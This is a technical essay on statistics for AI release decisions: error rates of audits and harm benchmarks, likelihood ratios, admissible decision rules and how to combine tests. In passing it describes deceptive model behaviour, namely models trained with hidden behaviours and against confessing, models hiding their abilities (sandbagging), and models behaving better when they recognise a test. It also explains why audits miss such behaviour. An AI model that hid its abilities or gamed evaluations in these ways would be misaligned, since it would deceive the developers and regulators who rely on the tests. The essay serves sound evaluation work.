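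Detection rates also depend on how the flaw was planted. In AuditBench, the agent's average success rate across all tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It was 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned the same behaviours from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues do not know which group is more like the dangerous models developers may one day have to catch, so a cautious developer would use the lower rate.

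Planting a flaw can also damage the rest of the model. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 published reference models that follow a secret rule when answering questions such as whether to buy a car. These models' conversation scores had fallen to 86% of the original model's. In a separate set of 19 models, a tool that reads a model's internal activations recovered the planted quirk more easily from models that had kept more of their general knowledge, so damaged reference models would make the tool look worse than it is. Other training methods leave obvious traces in the activations, which would make some tools look better than they are. The paper recommends checking that a reference model shows the planted behaviour reliably, has kept its general abilities, and otherwise writes and reasons like the original.

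Acceptable reference models need the same care. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a detector that had raised no false alarms on clean models, all trained with the same recipe. When tested on six clean models, some trained with a different learning rate, it flagged two. Adjusting for how much each model's weights had changed removed both false alarms. However, the adjustment was checked on the same six models that had revealed the problem. Even if the adjusted detector raised no false alarms on six new models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 39%.

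### What a test with no harmful answers shows

If danger consists of giving harmful answers too often, a developer can calculate some error rates without any reference models. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a proportion *p* of prompts, and the tests use *n* independent prompts. The chance of seeing no harmful answers is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a model gives harmful answers to 1 in 1,000 prompts, the chance that a 520-prompt test finds none is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59%. That model would do harm about a thousand times in a million uses. A developer would need 2,995 prompts to bring the chance of finding no harmful answers below 5%.

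The same formula gives an upper limit on the harm rate after a clean test. The limit is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/520) = 0.0057

If a model gives no harmful answers in 520 independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its harm rate is at most 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. Dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same limit. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, so a model that gave no harmful answers on it would have a limit of 0.14%.

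The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. It is not the probability that this particular model's harm rate is below 0.57%, which would also depend on what the developer believed before the test. Even 0.57% may not be a low rate, since a model that answered a million prompts a day at that rate would give 5,700 harmful answers daily.

### How many trials it takes to tell two harm rates apart

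A decision rule needs the likelihood ratio of the result, which requires a harm rate for each state. Suppose that a dangerous model gives harmful answers at rate *p*₁ and an acceptable one at rate *p*₀. After *n* trials without harm, the likelihood ratio is:

[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ

To find the number of trials that brings this down to a target *t*, take logarithms and divide:

*n* = ln *t* / ln[(1 − *p*₁) / (1 − *p*₀)]

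For harm rates of 1% and 0.5% and a target of 1/100, the calculation is −4.605 / −0.005038 = 914.1, which rounds up to 915 trials. The table gives the results for lower rates, with the dangerous model's harm rate always twice that of the acceptable one.

| Harm rate if dangerous | Harm rate if acceptable | Likelihood ratio after 520 clean trials | Clean trials for a ratio of 1/10 | Clean trials for a ratio of 1/100 |
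|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.073 | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.77 | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.97 | 46,049 | 92,097 |

The number of trials needed rises in inverse proportion to the harm rates. A benchmark of 520 prompts gives strong evidence about harms that occur once in a hundred prompts, but almost none about harms that occur once in ten thousand. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 trials. Reaching a ratio of 1/100 for harms ten times rarer than those in the bottom row would take about 921,000 trials, so the developer would need another kind of evidence.

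A single harmful answer can also be evidence for either state, depending on the row. In the middle row, one harmful answer in 520 trials has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which is weak evidence of danger. In the top row the ratio is 0.15, which is fairly strong evidence that the model is acceptable, because a dangerous model would be expected to give about five harmful answers. Up to three would still favour the acceptable state, so a developer that had defined acceptable as a rate of 0.5% would be wrong to halt at the first. However, a harmful answer that testers can reproduce does prove that the model can give it, which may matter more for something like a weapon design.

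### How strong the evidence must be

The target for the likelihood ratio is Kaur's threshold for a choice between deploying and holding back, 1 / (loss ratio × prior odds). It follows from comparing the average losses of the two actions. A developer should deploy if:

posterior risk × loss from a wrong deployment ≤ (1 − posterior risk) × loss from a needless delay

Dividing both sides by (1 − posterior risk) and by the loss from a wrong deployment gives:

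posterior odds ≤ 1 / loss ratio

Dividing again by the prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio on the left and the threshold on the right.

A regulator that considers a wrong deployment a hundred times as bad as a needless delay, and starts from even odds that the model is dangerous, needs a likelihood ratio of 1/100 or lower to deploy. The last column of the table gives the number of clean trials this requires. If the prior risk is 5% instead, the threshold rises to 0.19, and 330 clean trials are enough when the harm rates being compared are 1% and 0.5%.

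Kaur's formula covers only two actions, deploying and halting. Adding the option to restrict gives the running example two thresholds, 2.4% for deploying and 28.6% for halting, or odds of 0.025 and 0.4. If the starting odds are even, these odds are also the thresholds for the likelihood ratio. The two-action formula has a single threshold of 0.1, so the developer would deploy at a ratio of 0.05 and halt at 0.2, although restricting is better in both cases. At harm rates of 1% and 0.5%, the two-action formula would allow deployment after 458 clean trials, but deploying without restrictions should take 733. A developer with a good restriction available needs more evidence before deploying without it.

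### Why a high attack success rate can prove little

Testers often report the proportion of attacks that make a model do something harmful. This rate measures how well the attacks work on the models tested, but a decision rule also requires data on how often the same attacks succeed against acceptable models.

Suppose one attack succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it succeeds against a new model, the likelihood ratio is 9, and if it fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Another attack also succeeds against 90% of dangerous models, but against 85% of acceptable ones. Its likelihood ratio is only 1.06 if it succeeds and 0.67 if it fails. Although both attacks succeed equally often against dangerous models, a result from the second changes the posterior risk much less. If an attack breaks both kinds of model equally often, its results carry no information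 about which kind a new model is.

These rates are Kaur's illustrations and do not describe real attacks, but they show how much testing a well-chosen attack could save. If the first attack fails once, that is as informative as about 4,400 harmless answers on a benchmark where the harm rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

The success rate of attacks against acceptable models is hard to measure because someone must first establish that the models are acceptable. A developer that knows only an upper bound on this rate can use that bound to interpret a failed attack. Doing so may understate how reassuring the failure is, so any error is on the side of caution.

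### Correlated prompts

All the sample sizes above assume independent trials. Benchmark authors often write many versions of the same request, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of prompts by:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of prompts in each family of similar ones, and *ρ* is the correlation between answers within a family. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 520 prompts give about as much information as 153 independent ones. The upper limit on the harm rate after a clean test rises from 0.57% to about 1.9%. This figure is rough because the correction was designed for variances. A beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary between families, gives a limit of about 1.2% for the same numbers, still about twice the original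 limit.

Prompts are even more strongly correlated when red-teamers adapt each one to the model's last answer. An expert who sends a hundred prompts this way has run one trial. To run a second, somebody has to start again without using anything learned in the first. Reference models can be correlated too. AuditBench's 16 runs per model make the estimate of each model's detection rate more precise, but the benchmark still covers only 14 behaviours.

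Published results do not always allow a correction. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. The company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were more harmful than the refusal. Readers can calculate a 95% interval for the proportion of prompts that produce such a response (0.33% to 3.09%), but not for the proportion of responses that are harmful, which is the rate users would experience.

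### Tests unlike real use

To apply the 0.57% limit to real use, a developer has to assume that the test prompts are like the ones users will send. If a model gives harmful answers only in Swahili, for example, and all the test prompts are in English, the tests will find no harmful answers however many prompts they contain. That result puts no limit on the harm that Swahili speakers could do with the model.

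Kaur checked this assumption for AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. The benchmarks' prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to 9,089 real queries from chatbot users. Those queries came mostly from ordinary use, so the comparison does not show how well the benchmarks represent deliberate attackers, who matter more for the worst harms. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that could settle the question.

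Automated audits have a similar weakness. An AI auditor invents a situation, plays the other people, and makes up the output of any software the tested model tries to use. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) cites a comparison in which 95% of audit transcripts were rated less realistic than matching transcripts from real use. The paper tests two remedies, which are putting the model inside software that real users run, such as Claude Code, and revising the auditor's actions after criticism. The revisions made audits more realistic for all four models in the experiment. Realism also matters because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use.

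### Weak elicitation

A dangerous model can also pass a test because the testers did not try hard enough. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) give an early example in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. Testers first found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit 5% of the cases in a benchmark of a common type of software vulnerability. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and instructions, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. A rule to halt any model scoring above 50% would have allowed its release based on the first test, but not the second.

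Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a test can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. For a decision rule, this limit matters less than the miss rate, which is how often testers fail to find an ability that a model has. A developer can estimate the miss rate by testing reference models that have the ability with the same effort. The estimate is useful only if the testers are at least as good as the people who might misuse the model, and a rate measured with a week of effort doesn't show much about what criminals could do in a year.

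More effort in testing can also increase false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that training a model on one correct answer to a test task restored the full performance of both models that had been hiding their abilities. But the same training sometimes improved models that weren't hiding anything, making them look as if they had been. A developer that adopts a stronger method should therefore measure both error rates again.

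### Choosing a threshold from pilot data

Most tests produce a score, and the developer has to choose the threshold at which to raise an alarm. If it uses the same reference models to choose the threshold and to estimate the error rates, the estimates will be too low. Suppose it sets the threshold just low enough to catch all 20 of its dangerous reference models. The measured miss rate is then zero, but the test has a 1 in 21 chance of missing the next dangerous model of the same kind, because that is the chance that the model scores lower than all 20.

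The error is largest when there are very few clean models to compare against. The backdoor detector in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* raises an alarm when a model scores higher than every clean model set aside for comparison. For one family of models, there was only one such model, so the next clean model of the same kind has an even chance of scoring higher and raising a false alarm.

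The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of data and measure the errors on another. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with 50 harmless prompts for each purpose. Even with no false alarms in the second set, 50 prompts would only show that the rate was below 5.8%. The prompts also all go to the same model, so they cannot show how the rate varies between models.

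Developers with little data may not want to split it. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, offer a way to test many candidate rules on the same pilot data and still trust the one they choose. The rules determine when an organisation can release an AI system's answers without human review. One AI model writes an answer, another scores it, and the first can try again if the score is too low. Each candidate rule combines a passing score with a maximum number of attempts. Experts then check a sample of the answers that passed.

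1. For each candidate, assume that its error rate is at the highest level the organisation will tolerate, and calculate the probability of seeing as few errors as the experts found, or fewer.
2. Put the candidates in order, starting with the smallest probability.
3. Approve them one by one, using a stricter standard than a single test would need, and stop at the first failure.
4. Among the approved candidates, choose the one that releases the most answers.

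The stricter standard is necessary because some bad rules will look good by luck. If 20 rules each had an error rate exactly at the limit, and each had an independent 5% chance of being wrongly approved, the chance of at least one wrong approval would be 64%. Cho and Sun's method keeps the chance of any wrong approval below a level set in advance, such as 5%, even when the rules share data. This makes it safe to choose whichever approved rule looks best.

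In a trial on questions about financial reports, the organisation would tolerate errors in up to 5% of released answers. As experts checked more answers, the share that the system could release without review rose from 2.5% to 24.2%, and about 1.2% of released answers were wrong. Simpler rules, which released an answer after consistently high scores, either exceeded the 5% limit or released at most 1.3% of answers.

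A developer could use Cho and Sun's method to choose an alarm threshold for releasing whole models, although Cho and Sun do not study such releases. Suppose the developer will accept a miss rate of at most 10%, has 60 dangerous reference models, and is considering five thresholds. The strictest misses none of the 60, the next misses one, and the others miss three or more. If the true miss rate were 10%, the chance of no misses would be 0.18%, and the chance of at most one would be 1.4%. Both thresholds would pass separate tests at the 5% level. With equal weights, the joint method requires a probability below 1% (5%/5) for the first approval and below 1.25% (5%/4) for the second, so only the strictest threshold passes. The developer then has to accept that threshold's false alarms unless it can find more reference models.

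## Discarding rules that do worse whatever the truth

A developer that has calculated every possible rule's expected loss in each of the two states can discard many of the rules without knowing how likely danger is. One rule *dominates* another if its expected loss is no higher in either state and lower in at least one. The developer can discard any dominated rule, because the rule that dominates it is at least as good whichever state is true. A rule that no other rule dominates is *admissible*.

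In *Bayes with No Shame*, Polson and Zantedeschi (2026) compare using a dominated rule to shame, which the philosopher Bernard Williams described as falling short of a standard one accepts oneself. The standard here is the developer's own table of losses, so the developer cannot dismiss the criticism by saying that critics have different values.

### The seven rules that survive

We can compare all the rules at once by plotting each one as a point, with its expected loss when the model is acceptable on the horizontal axis and its expected loss when the model is dangerous on the vertical axis. Points further left and further down are better.

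Each test result adds an amount to each of a rule's two expected losses. The next table shows these amounts for the running example. The first number in each cell applies if the model is acceptable, and the second if it is dangerous.

| Action | After a clean result | After a mixed result | After an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 0 and 10 | 0 and 45 | 0 and 45 |
| Restrict | 1.6 and 2 | 0.3 and 9 | 0.1 and 9 |
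| Halt | 8 and 0 | 1.5 and 0 | 0.5 and 0 |

To find the expected losses of a rule, take one cell from each column and add them up. Deploying after a clean result and halting after the other two, for example, gives 0 + 1.5 + 0.5 = 2 if the model is acceptable and 10 + 0 + 0 = 10 if it is dangerous. Doing this for all 27 rules shows that 20 of them are dominated. These seven remain:

| Clean | Mixed | Alarm | Expected loss if acceptable | Expected loss if dangerous |
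|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy | Deploy | Deploy | 0 | 100 |
| Deploy | Deploy | Restrict | 0.1 | 64 |
| Deploy | Restrict | Restrict | 0.4 | 28 |
| Deploy | Restrict | Halt | 0.8 | 19 |
| Deploy | Halt | Halt | 2 | 10 |
| Restrict | Halt | Halt | 3.6 | 2 |
| Halt | Halt | Halt | 10 | 0 |

Each rule responds more strictly than the one above it to exactly one test result, and the trade-off gets worse with each step. Restricting instead of deploying after an alarm lowers the loss for a dangerous model by 36 and raises the loss for an acceptable one by only 0.1. The last step, halting instead of restricting after a clean result, lowers the loss for a dangerous model by 2 and raises the loss for an acceptable one by 6.4. Whether a step is worth taking depends on the prior risk.

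### Three plausible rules that fail

A release committee might choose the simple rule of halting a model after an alarm and deploying it otherwise. The expected loss is 0.5 for an acceptable model and 55 for a dangerous one. Both losses are lower, at 0.4 and 28, if the committee deploys after a clean result and restricts after anything else. Of 100 dangerous models, the first rule would release 55 without restrictions, and the second would release 10. Of 100 acceptable models, the first rule would halt 5, which causes a greater loss than restricting 20, as the second would.

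A cautious developer might restrict every model, whatever the tests show. The expected loss is then 2 for an acceptable model and 20 for a dangerous one, compared with 0.8 and 19 under the three-tier rule. For acceptable models, most of the difference comes from restricting the 80% that get a clean result. For dangerous models, the three-tier rule loses 8 more by deploying the 10% that get a clean result, but loses 9 less by halting the 45% that raise an alarm.

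The last rule deploys after a clean result, halts after a mixed one and restricts after an alarm. A developer could drift into this rule if its staff took mixed results seriously but dismissed alarms as bugs in the test. Its expected loss is 1.6 if the model is acceptable and 19 if it is dangerous. The three-tier rule has half the loss if the model is acceptable and the same loss if it is dangerous.

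### Why a worse result should not get a milder action

A dangerous model is equally likely to produce a mixed result and an alarm, so swapping the actions for those two results doesn't change the expected loss if the model is dangerous. An acceptable model produces a mixed result 15% of the time and an alarm 5% of the time. Halting on an alarm instead of a mixed result therefore halts fewer acceptable models, which lowers the expected loss for an acceptable model by 0.10 × 8 = 0.8.

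The same argument works when a dangerous model is not equally likely to produce the two results, except that the developer swaps the actions only part of the time. Suppose that result *x* has a likelihood ratio of *r*ₓ, result *y* has a higher one of *r*ᵧ, and a rule takes the harsher action after *x*. Take a slice of each result that has the same small probability *ε* if the model is dangerous. By the definition of the likelihood ratio, the slices have probabilities *ε*/*r*ₓ and *ε*/*r*ᵧ if the model is acceptable. Swapping the actions on the two slices leaves the expected loss for a dangerous model unchanged. It changes the expected loss for an acceptable one by:

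(loss from the harsher action − loss from the milder action) × (*ε*/*r*ᵧ − *ε*/*r*ₓ)

Both losses here are for an acceptable model, so the first bracket is positive. The second is negative because *r*ᵧ is larger than *r*ₓ. The swap therefore lowers the expected loss for an acceptable model and does not raise it for a dangerous one.

A rule is *monotone* if its action never becomes milder as the likelihood ratio rises. In the example, 17 of the 27 rules are not monotone, and all 17 are dominated. When the only actions are deploying and halting, a monotone rule is a threshold on the likelihood ratio, the form of test that Neyman and Pearson proved best.

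*The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (Karlin and Rubin, 1956) extended this to any finite number of actions and to problems with many states. Karlin and Rubin assumed that a single number summarises the result and that the likelihood ratio between any two states moves in one direction as that number rises. Under some conditions on the losses, they proved that for every rule, some monotone rule does at least as well in every state.

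The number of harmful answers to a set of independent prompts meets the assumption about likelihood ratios. A benchmark of 520 prompts has 521 possible counts, so the number of possible rules with three actions has 249 digits. Only 136,503 of these rules are monotone, and a developer can specify any of them with two cutoffs, deploying for counts up to the first, restricting for counts above the first and up to the second, and halting for counts above the second.

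Whether a rule is dominated depends on the order of the likelihood ratios, which may differ from the order of the scores. Suppose that 2% of acceptable models and 10% of dangerous ones score close to zero on a test of hacking ability, because some dangerous models hide what they can do. A score near zero then has a likelihood ratio of 5, so it is stronger evidence of danger than a mixed result in the running example. A developer that deployed after such a score but restricted after a somewhat higher score with a ratio of 2 would be using a dominated rule.

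If there are several kinds of danger, there may be no single order from safe to dangerous. One result could suggest that a model helps with fraud but not with biological weapons, while another suggests the reverse. Karlin and Rubin's theorem does not apply then, and the developer has to compare the rules' expected losses state by state.

### Rules that use chance

A *randomised rule* chooses among actions with set probabilities. Suppose a regulator wants the expected loss for acceptable models to be no higher than 0.5. The third rule in the table, which restricts after an alarm, gives 0.4, and the three-tier rule, which halts, gives 0.8. A developer that halted after a randomly chosen quarter of alarms and restricted after the rest would have an expected loss of 0.5 for acceptable models and 25.75 for dangerous ones, compared with 28 for dangerous ones if it always restricted after an alarm.

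On the plot, a mixture of two rules lies on the straight line between them. Mixtures of neighbouring rules in the table of seven are also admissible, but mixtures of rules further apart are not, and some are very bad. For example, tossing a coin to decide whether to deploy every model or halt every model gives expected losses of 5 and 50, while the sixth rule in the table has lower losses of 3.6 and 2.

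A mixture can also dominate a rule that no single rule dominates. Suppose a better restriction reduced the loss from a restricted dangerous model from 20 to 14. Deploying after a clean result and halting after the others would still have expected losses of 2 and 10, and none of the other 26 rules would do as well in both states. But a developer could get expected losses of 2 and 9.85 by using the three-tier rule a quarter of the time and, the rest of the time, halting after an alarm and restricting after any other result. The restriction in an earlier section lost to a lottery between deploying and halting for the same reason.

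In the original example, no mixture dominates any of the seven rules. A developer that knows its prior risk has no need to randomise. Randomising mainly helps someone who must meet a fixed limit on one of the two losses, and a randomly chosen halt would be hard to explain to the company affected.

### Every admissible rule is best for some prior risk

The *complete class theorem*, which goes back to Wald and the statistician David Blackwell, shows that if there are finitely many states, every admissible rule is Bayes-optimal for some prior risk, meaning that no other rule has a lower average loss at that prior risk. A developer that uses an admissible rule is therefore acting as if it had a prior risk, even if it refuses to name one.

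The proof is geometric. Polson and Zantedeschi give it for any finite number of states, and with two states it goes as follows.

1. Plot the expected losses of every rule, including the randomised ones. Mixing any two rules fills in the line between them, so the points form a convex set, which is a shape without dents or holes.
2. Add every point that lies above or to the right of a point in the set. The new points are no better than the old ones, and the enlarged set is still convex.
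3. Pick an admissible rule. Its point must lie on the edge of the enlarged set. If it lay inside, there would be points in the set both lower and further to the left, and some rule would dominate it.
4. Draw a straight line through that point so that the whole set lies on one side of it. This is possible at any edge point of a convex set. The line gives a weight to each of the two expected losses, and no point in the set has a smaller weighted sum than the chosen rule.
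5. Neither weight can be negative. The enlarged set continues upwards and to the right for ever, so a negative weight would make the sum as small as one liked.
6. Divide both weights by their total so that they add up to 1. They are now a prior, and the chosen rule has the lowest average loss for it.

Moving to the three-tier rule from the rule above it in the table lowers the loss in the dangerous state by 9 and raises the loss in the acceptable state by 0.4, a slope of 22.5. Moving on to the rule below lowers the dangerous-state loss by another 9 and raises the acceptable-state loss by 1.2, a slope of 7.5. Any line with a slope between 7.5 and 22.5 therefore touches the set only at the three-tier rule. The slope is the weight on the acceptable state divided by the weight on the dangerous state, so the three-tier rule is best when the prior odds of danger are between 1/22.5 and 1/7.5, which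 is a prior risk of 4.3% to 11.8%.

The theorem also explains why three of the ten monotone rules fail. Restricting is the best action when the posterior odds of danger are between 0.025 and 0.4, a sixteenfold range. Whatever the prior risk, the odds after an alarm are three times the odds after a mixed result, so they can't be below 0.025 after a mixed result and above 0.4 after an alarm. This eliminates the rule that deploys after a mixed result and halts after an alarm. The odds after an alarm are 72 times the odds after a clean result, so restricting can't be best after both, which eliminates restricting every model. The odds after a mixed result are 24 times the odds after a clean result, which eliminates restricting after both of those and halting after an alarm.

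As the prior risk rises from 0 to 100%, the best action after each result changes twice, first from deploy to restrict and then from restrict to halt. Three results give six changes, so seven rules remain. If no two changes coincide, a test with ten possible results has 20 changes, which leaves 21 of the 59,049 rules, not counting mixtures.

### When the theorem holds

The theorem is slightly weaker when there are infinitely many states, such as every possible harm rate between 0 and 1. Some admissible rules may then only be limits of rules that are optimal for some prior, without being optimal for any prior themselves. The proof also requires that a sequence of better and better rules has a limit that is itself a rule, which is always true if the numbers of results and actions are finite.

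Polson and Zantedeschi's geometric proof also needs finite losses. Suppose any use of a dangerous model, even restricted use, carries an infinite loss. Every rule in the running example except always halting then has an infinite expected loss when the model is dangerous. Among those rules, always deploying has the lowest loss when the model is acceptable, so it dominates the others. The only admissible rules without randomisation are then always deploying and always halting.

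The converse of the theorem, that a Bayes-optimal rule is admissible, holds for finitely many states if the prior gives each of them some probability. If the prior gives a state zero probability, a dominated rule can have the same expected loss as the rule that dominates it. Suppose a developer is certain that its model is dangerous, and that halting the release would remove all the danger. Halting the release has a loss of 10 if the model is safe and 0 if it is dangerous. Stopping training as well has losses of 15 and 0. The developer is indifferent between the two because it considers only the dangerous case, where both losses are zero. But halting the release alone dominates doing both, because its loss is lower if the model is safe.

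### Combining two tests

Developers usually run several tests, and an obvious way to combine them is to count how many the model fails. Suppose test A flags 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, while test B flags 60% of dangerous models and 40% of acceptable ones. Suppose also that the tests are independent given the state, meaning that among dangerous models, and separately among acceptable ones, one test's result doesn't help predict the other's. The two tests together have four possible results.

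| Result | Probability if acceptable | Probability if dangerous | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 0.54 | 0.04 | 0.074 |
| Fails B only | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Fails A only | 0.06 | 0.36 | 6 |
| Fails both | 0.04 | 0.54 | 13.5 |

A developer that counts failures might deploy if there are none, restrict if there is one and halt if there are two. With the losses from the running example, its expected losses are:

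- if the model is acceptable: 0.42 × 2 + 0.04 × 10 = 1.24
- if the model is dangerous: 0.04 × 100 + 0.42 × 20 = 12.4

If a developer ignored test B, deployed every model that passed test A and halted every model that failed it, its expected losses in the two states would be 1.0 and 10. Counting failures on both tests gives a higher expected loss in each state than using only A, the better test.

Counting failures goes wrong because it treats failing only A and failing only B as the same result. A model that fails only A is six times as likely to come from the dangerous group as from the acceptable group, and the ratio is reversed for a model that fails only B. In van Rooyen's terms, the count is a corrupted version of the original experiment. A developer can work out the count from the individual results, but can't tell from a count of one which test the model failed.

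Multiplying the likelihood ratios gives each test its proper weight. Failing A has a ratio of 9 and failing B a ratio of 1.5, so failing both has a ratio of 13.5. The ratios for passing are 1/9 for A and 2/3 for B. Developers who prefer to add scores can take logarithms. Failing A then adds 2.20 points and failing B adds 0.41, while passing subtracts the same amounts, so A counts more than five times as much as B.

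With these weights, test B is useful for deciding how strict to be. One admissible rule deploys any model that passes A, restricts a model that fails only A and halts a model that fails both. Its expected loss is 0.52 for a safe model and 17.2 for an unsafe one. At a prior risk of 5%, its average loss is 1.35, compared with 1.45 for using A alone and 1.80 for counting. Another admissible rule, which suits a higher prior risk, deploys only models that pass both tests, restricts those that fail only B and halts those that fail A. Its expected losses are 1.72 for a safe model and 5.2 for an unsafe one.

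Using test A alone is also admissible, even when the developer has B's results, because it is the best rule at any prior risk between 6.25% and 13%. In that range, neither result of B is strong enough to change the action.

### Tests that overlap

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct only if the tests are independent given the state. In the extreme case, a developer runs test A twice with the same prompts and always gets the same result. If the model passes both times, the second pass adds no information, so the likelihood ratio is still 1/9, but multiplying gives 1/81. At a prior risk of 20%, the true posterior risk is 2.7%, and the developer should restrict the model. The multiplied ratio gives 0.31%, so the developer would wrongly deploy it without restrictions. The same mistake after a failure would make the developer too strict.

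Overlap can also change whether failing a test counts for or against a model. Suppose that tests A and B are still independent for acceptable models, but that A flags every dangerous model that B flags. Among dangerous models, 60% then fail both tests, 30% fail only A, 10% pass both and none fail only B. Each test has the same error rates as before. But a model that passes A and fails B must now be acceptable, while one that passes both could still be dangerous, with a likelihood ratio of 0.19.

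To find such a pattern, a developer has to run both tests on the same reference models and count each combination of results, because the tests' separate error rates don't show it. Two tests have four combinations, but ten have 1,024, far more than the 56 models in AuditBench. A developer with that many tests could group those that share prompts or methods, measure each group as a single test and multiply only across the groups.

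### Combining scores

A developer that reduces every score to pass or fail before combining the tests discards information about how far each score was from its threshold. If it keeps the scores, it must decide which combinations are good enough for release, a set that statisticians call the acceptance region.

Birnbaum (1955), in *Characterizations of Complete Classes of Tests of Some Multiparametric Hypotheses*, identified which tests are admissible when the acceptable state is a single known distribution and the scores come from an exponential family, such as the normal, binomial or Poisson distributions. The main condition, which Owen (2009) explains in *Karl Pearson's meta-analysis revisited*, is that the acceptance region must be convex. This means that if two combinations of scores are both good enough for release, so is every combination on the straight line between them.

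This condition excludes the rule of raising an alarm only when all the tests agree. Suppose two tests each give acceptable models an average score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the developer halts a model only if both scores are above 2. The developer then releases models that score 5 and 0 or 0 and 5, but halts a model that scores 2.5 on both, which is halfway between them. *An adaptively weighted statistic for detecting differential gene expression* (2011) likewise finds that a method for combining gene studies is inadmissible if it depends only on the least significant study. Raising an alarm when any score is above its threshold passes the condition, because any pair of scores on a straight line between two accepted pairs is also accepted.

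Likelihood ratios show the flaw in requiring both tests to agree. A model could be dangerous in more than one way, and each way has its own likelihood ratio. *Optimal Decision Rules for Composite Binary Hypothesis Testing under Neyman-Pearson Framework* (2025) shows that, with one acceptable state and several dangerous ones, the best rules apply a threshold to a weighted likelihood ratio. Suppose danger raises one of the two scores by 3 on average, and is equally likely to affect either. Scores of 5 and 0 then have an average likelihood ratio of about 18,000, while scores of 2.5 and 2.5 have one of about 20. The developer that halts only when both tests indicate danger releases the first model and halts the second, although the evidence against the first is about 900 times as strong.

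This holds in general because each likelihood ratio in an exponential family is the exponential of a weighted sum of the scores. Exponential curves bend upwards, and so does any weighted average of them. Between any two points, the average is never higher than the larger of its values at those points, so accepting whenever it falls below a threshold always gives a convex acceptance region.

Convexity is necessary for a rule to be admissible, but not always sufficient. According to Owen, Birnbaum claimed in a 1955 paper that it is sufficient but left out the condition that the possible effects have no upper limit. Matthes and Truax proved in 1967 that this condition is needed. A theorem in Stein's *The Admissibility of Hotelling's T^2-Test* (1956), based on a method of Birnbaum and Lehmann, implies that convexity is sufficient when the condition holds. A developer that knows a limit on how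 far danger can raise a score can therefore use convexity to reject a rule, but not to show that a rule is admissible.

### How far to trust the criterion

An admissible rule can still be a bad one. In the running example, always deploying and always halting are both admissible, though neither uses the test results. Always deploying is the only rule with zero loss if the model is acceptable, and always halting is the only one with zero loss if it is dangerous, so no other rule can dominate either of them. Proving that a release rule is admissible shows only that it is best for some prior risk, which may be an absurd one.

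The error rates also affect which rules survive. Suppose a dangerous model gets a clean result with probability *m*, and its other results split evenly between mixed and alarm. The likelihood ratios of an alarm and a clean result then differ by a factor of 8(1 − *m*)/*m*. Restricting every model is admissible if this factor is at most 16, which means *m* is at least one third. With 2 clean results from 20 dangerous reference models, the 95% interval for *m* ends at 31.7%, so the developer can narrowly rule out restricting every model. The developer could not rule it out with a test as weak as the best audit in AuditBench, which missed the planted flaw 42% of the time.

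Assumptions about the distribution of scores matter in the same way. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine tests, multiplies their p-values. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. Marden's *Combining Independent One-Sided Noncentral t or Normal Mean Tests* found that the method is admissible if the test statistics follow a normal distribution, but inadmissible if they follow the *t* distribution, which applies when researchers estimate the variance from the data.

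The choice of loss can matter just as much. Suppose a tester has to state the probability that a model's next answer will be harmful, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what then happens. An obvious forecast is the proportion of harmful answers so far, which is zero after 520 harmless ones. If the next answer is harmful, the penalty is infinite, so the expected loss is infinite at every harm rate between 0 and 1. Adding half a harmful answer to the count and one prompt to the total gives a forecast of 0.5/521, or about 0.1%. Polson and Zantedeschi show that this adjusted forecast dominates the obvious one at every sample size. Their argument no longer works if the penalty has an upper limit.

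A developer can also discard a good rule by mistake. In 1954, Birnbaum appeared to prove that Karl Pearson's method of combining tests was inadmissible, and statisticians avoided it for more than fifty years. Owen found that Birnbaum had misread a description of the method and analysed a different one. Pearson's method is admissible for normally distributed statistics, and it was well suited to a study that screened 8,932 mouse genes for links with age. Before rejecting a rule because a paper says it is dominated, a developer should check that the paper examined the same rule under the same assumptions.

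Sometimes the definition of "better" is at fault. In *Admissibility in partial conjunction testing*, Wang and Owen (2015) study tests of whether at least a given number of effects are real. They prove that when this number is more than one, tests that are not monotone always dominate monotone ones. To see how this can happen, suppose a regulator wants to halt models that have two dangerous abilities, and accepts at most a 5% chance of halting a model that lacks at least one of them. It has an independent test for each ability, and the natural rule is to halt if both p-values are at most 0.05.

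The regulator could also halt models whose p-values are both between 0.05 and 0.10. If a model lacks one of the abilities, the p-value for that ability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, so the chance of a halt is still at most 5% whatever the other test shows. The larger rule halts more models that have both abilities, so by this standard it dominates the natural rule. But it halts a model with p-values of 0.08 and 0.08 and releases one with 0.01 and 0.08, although the evidence against the second is stronger.

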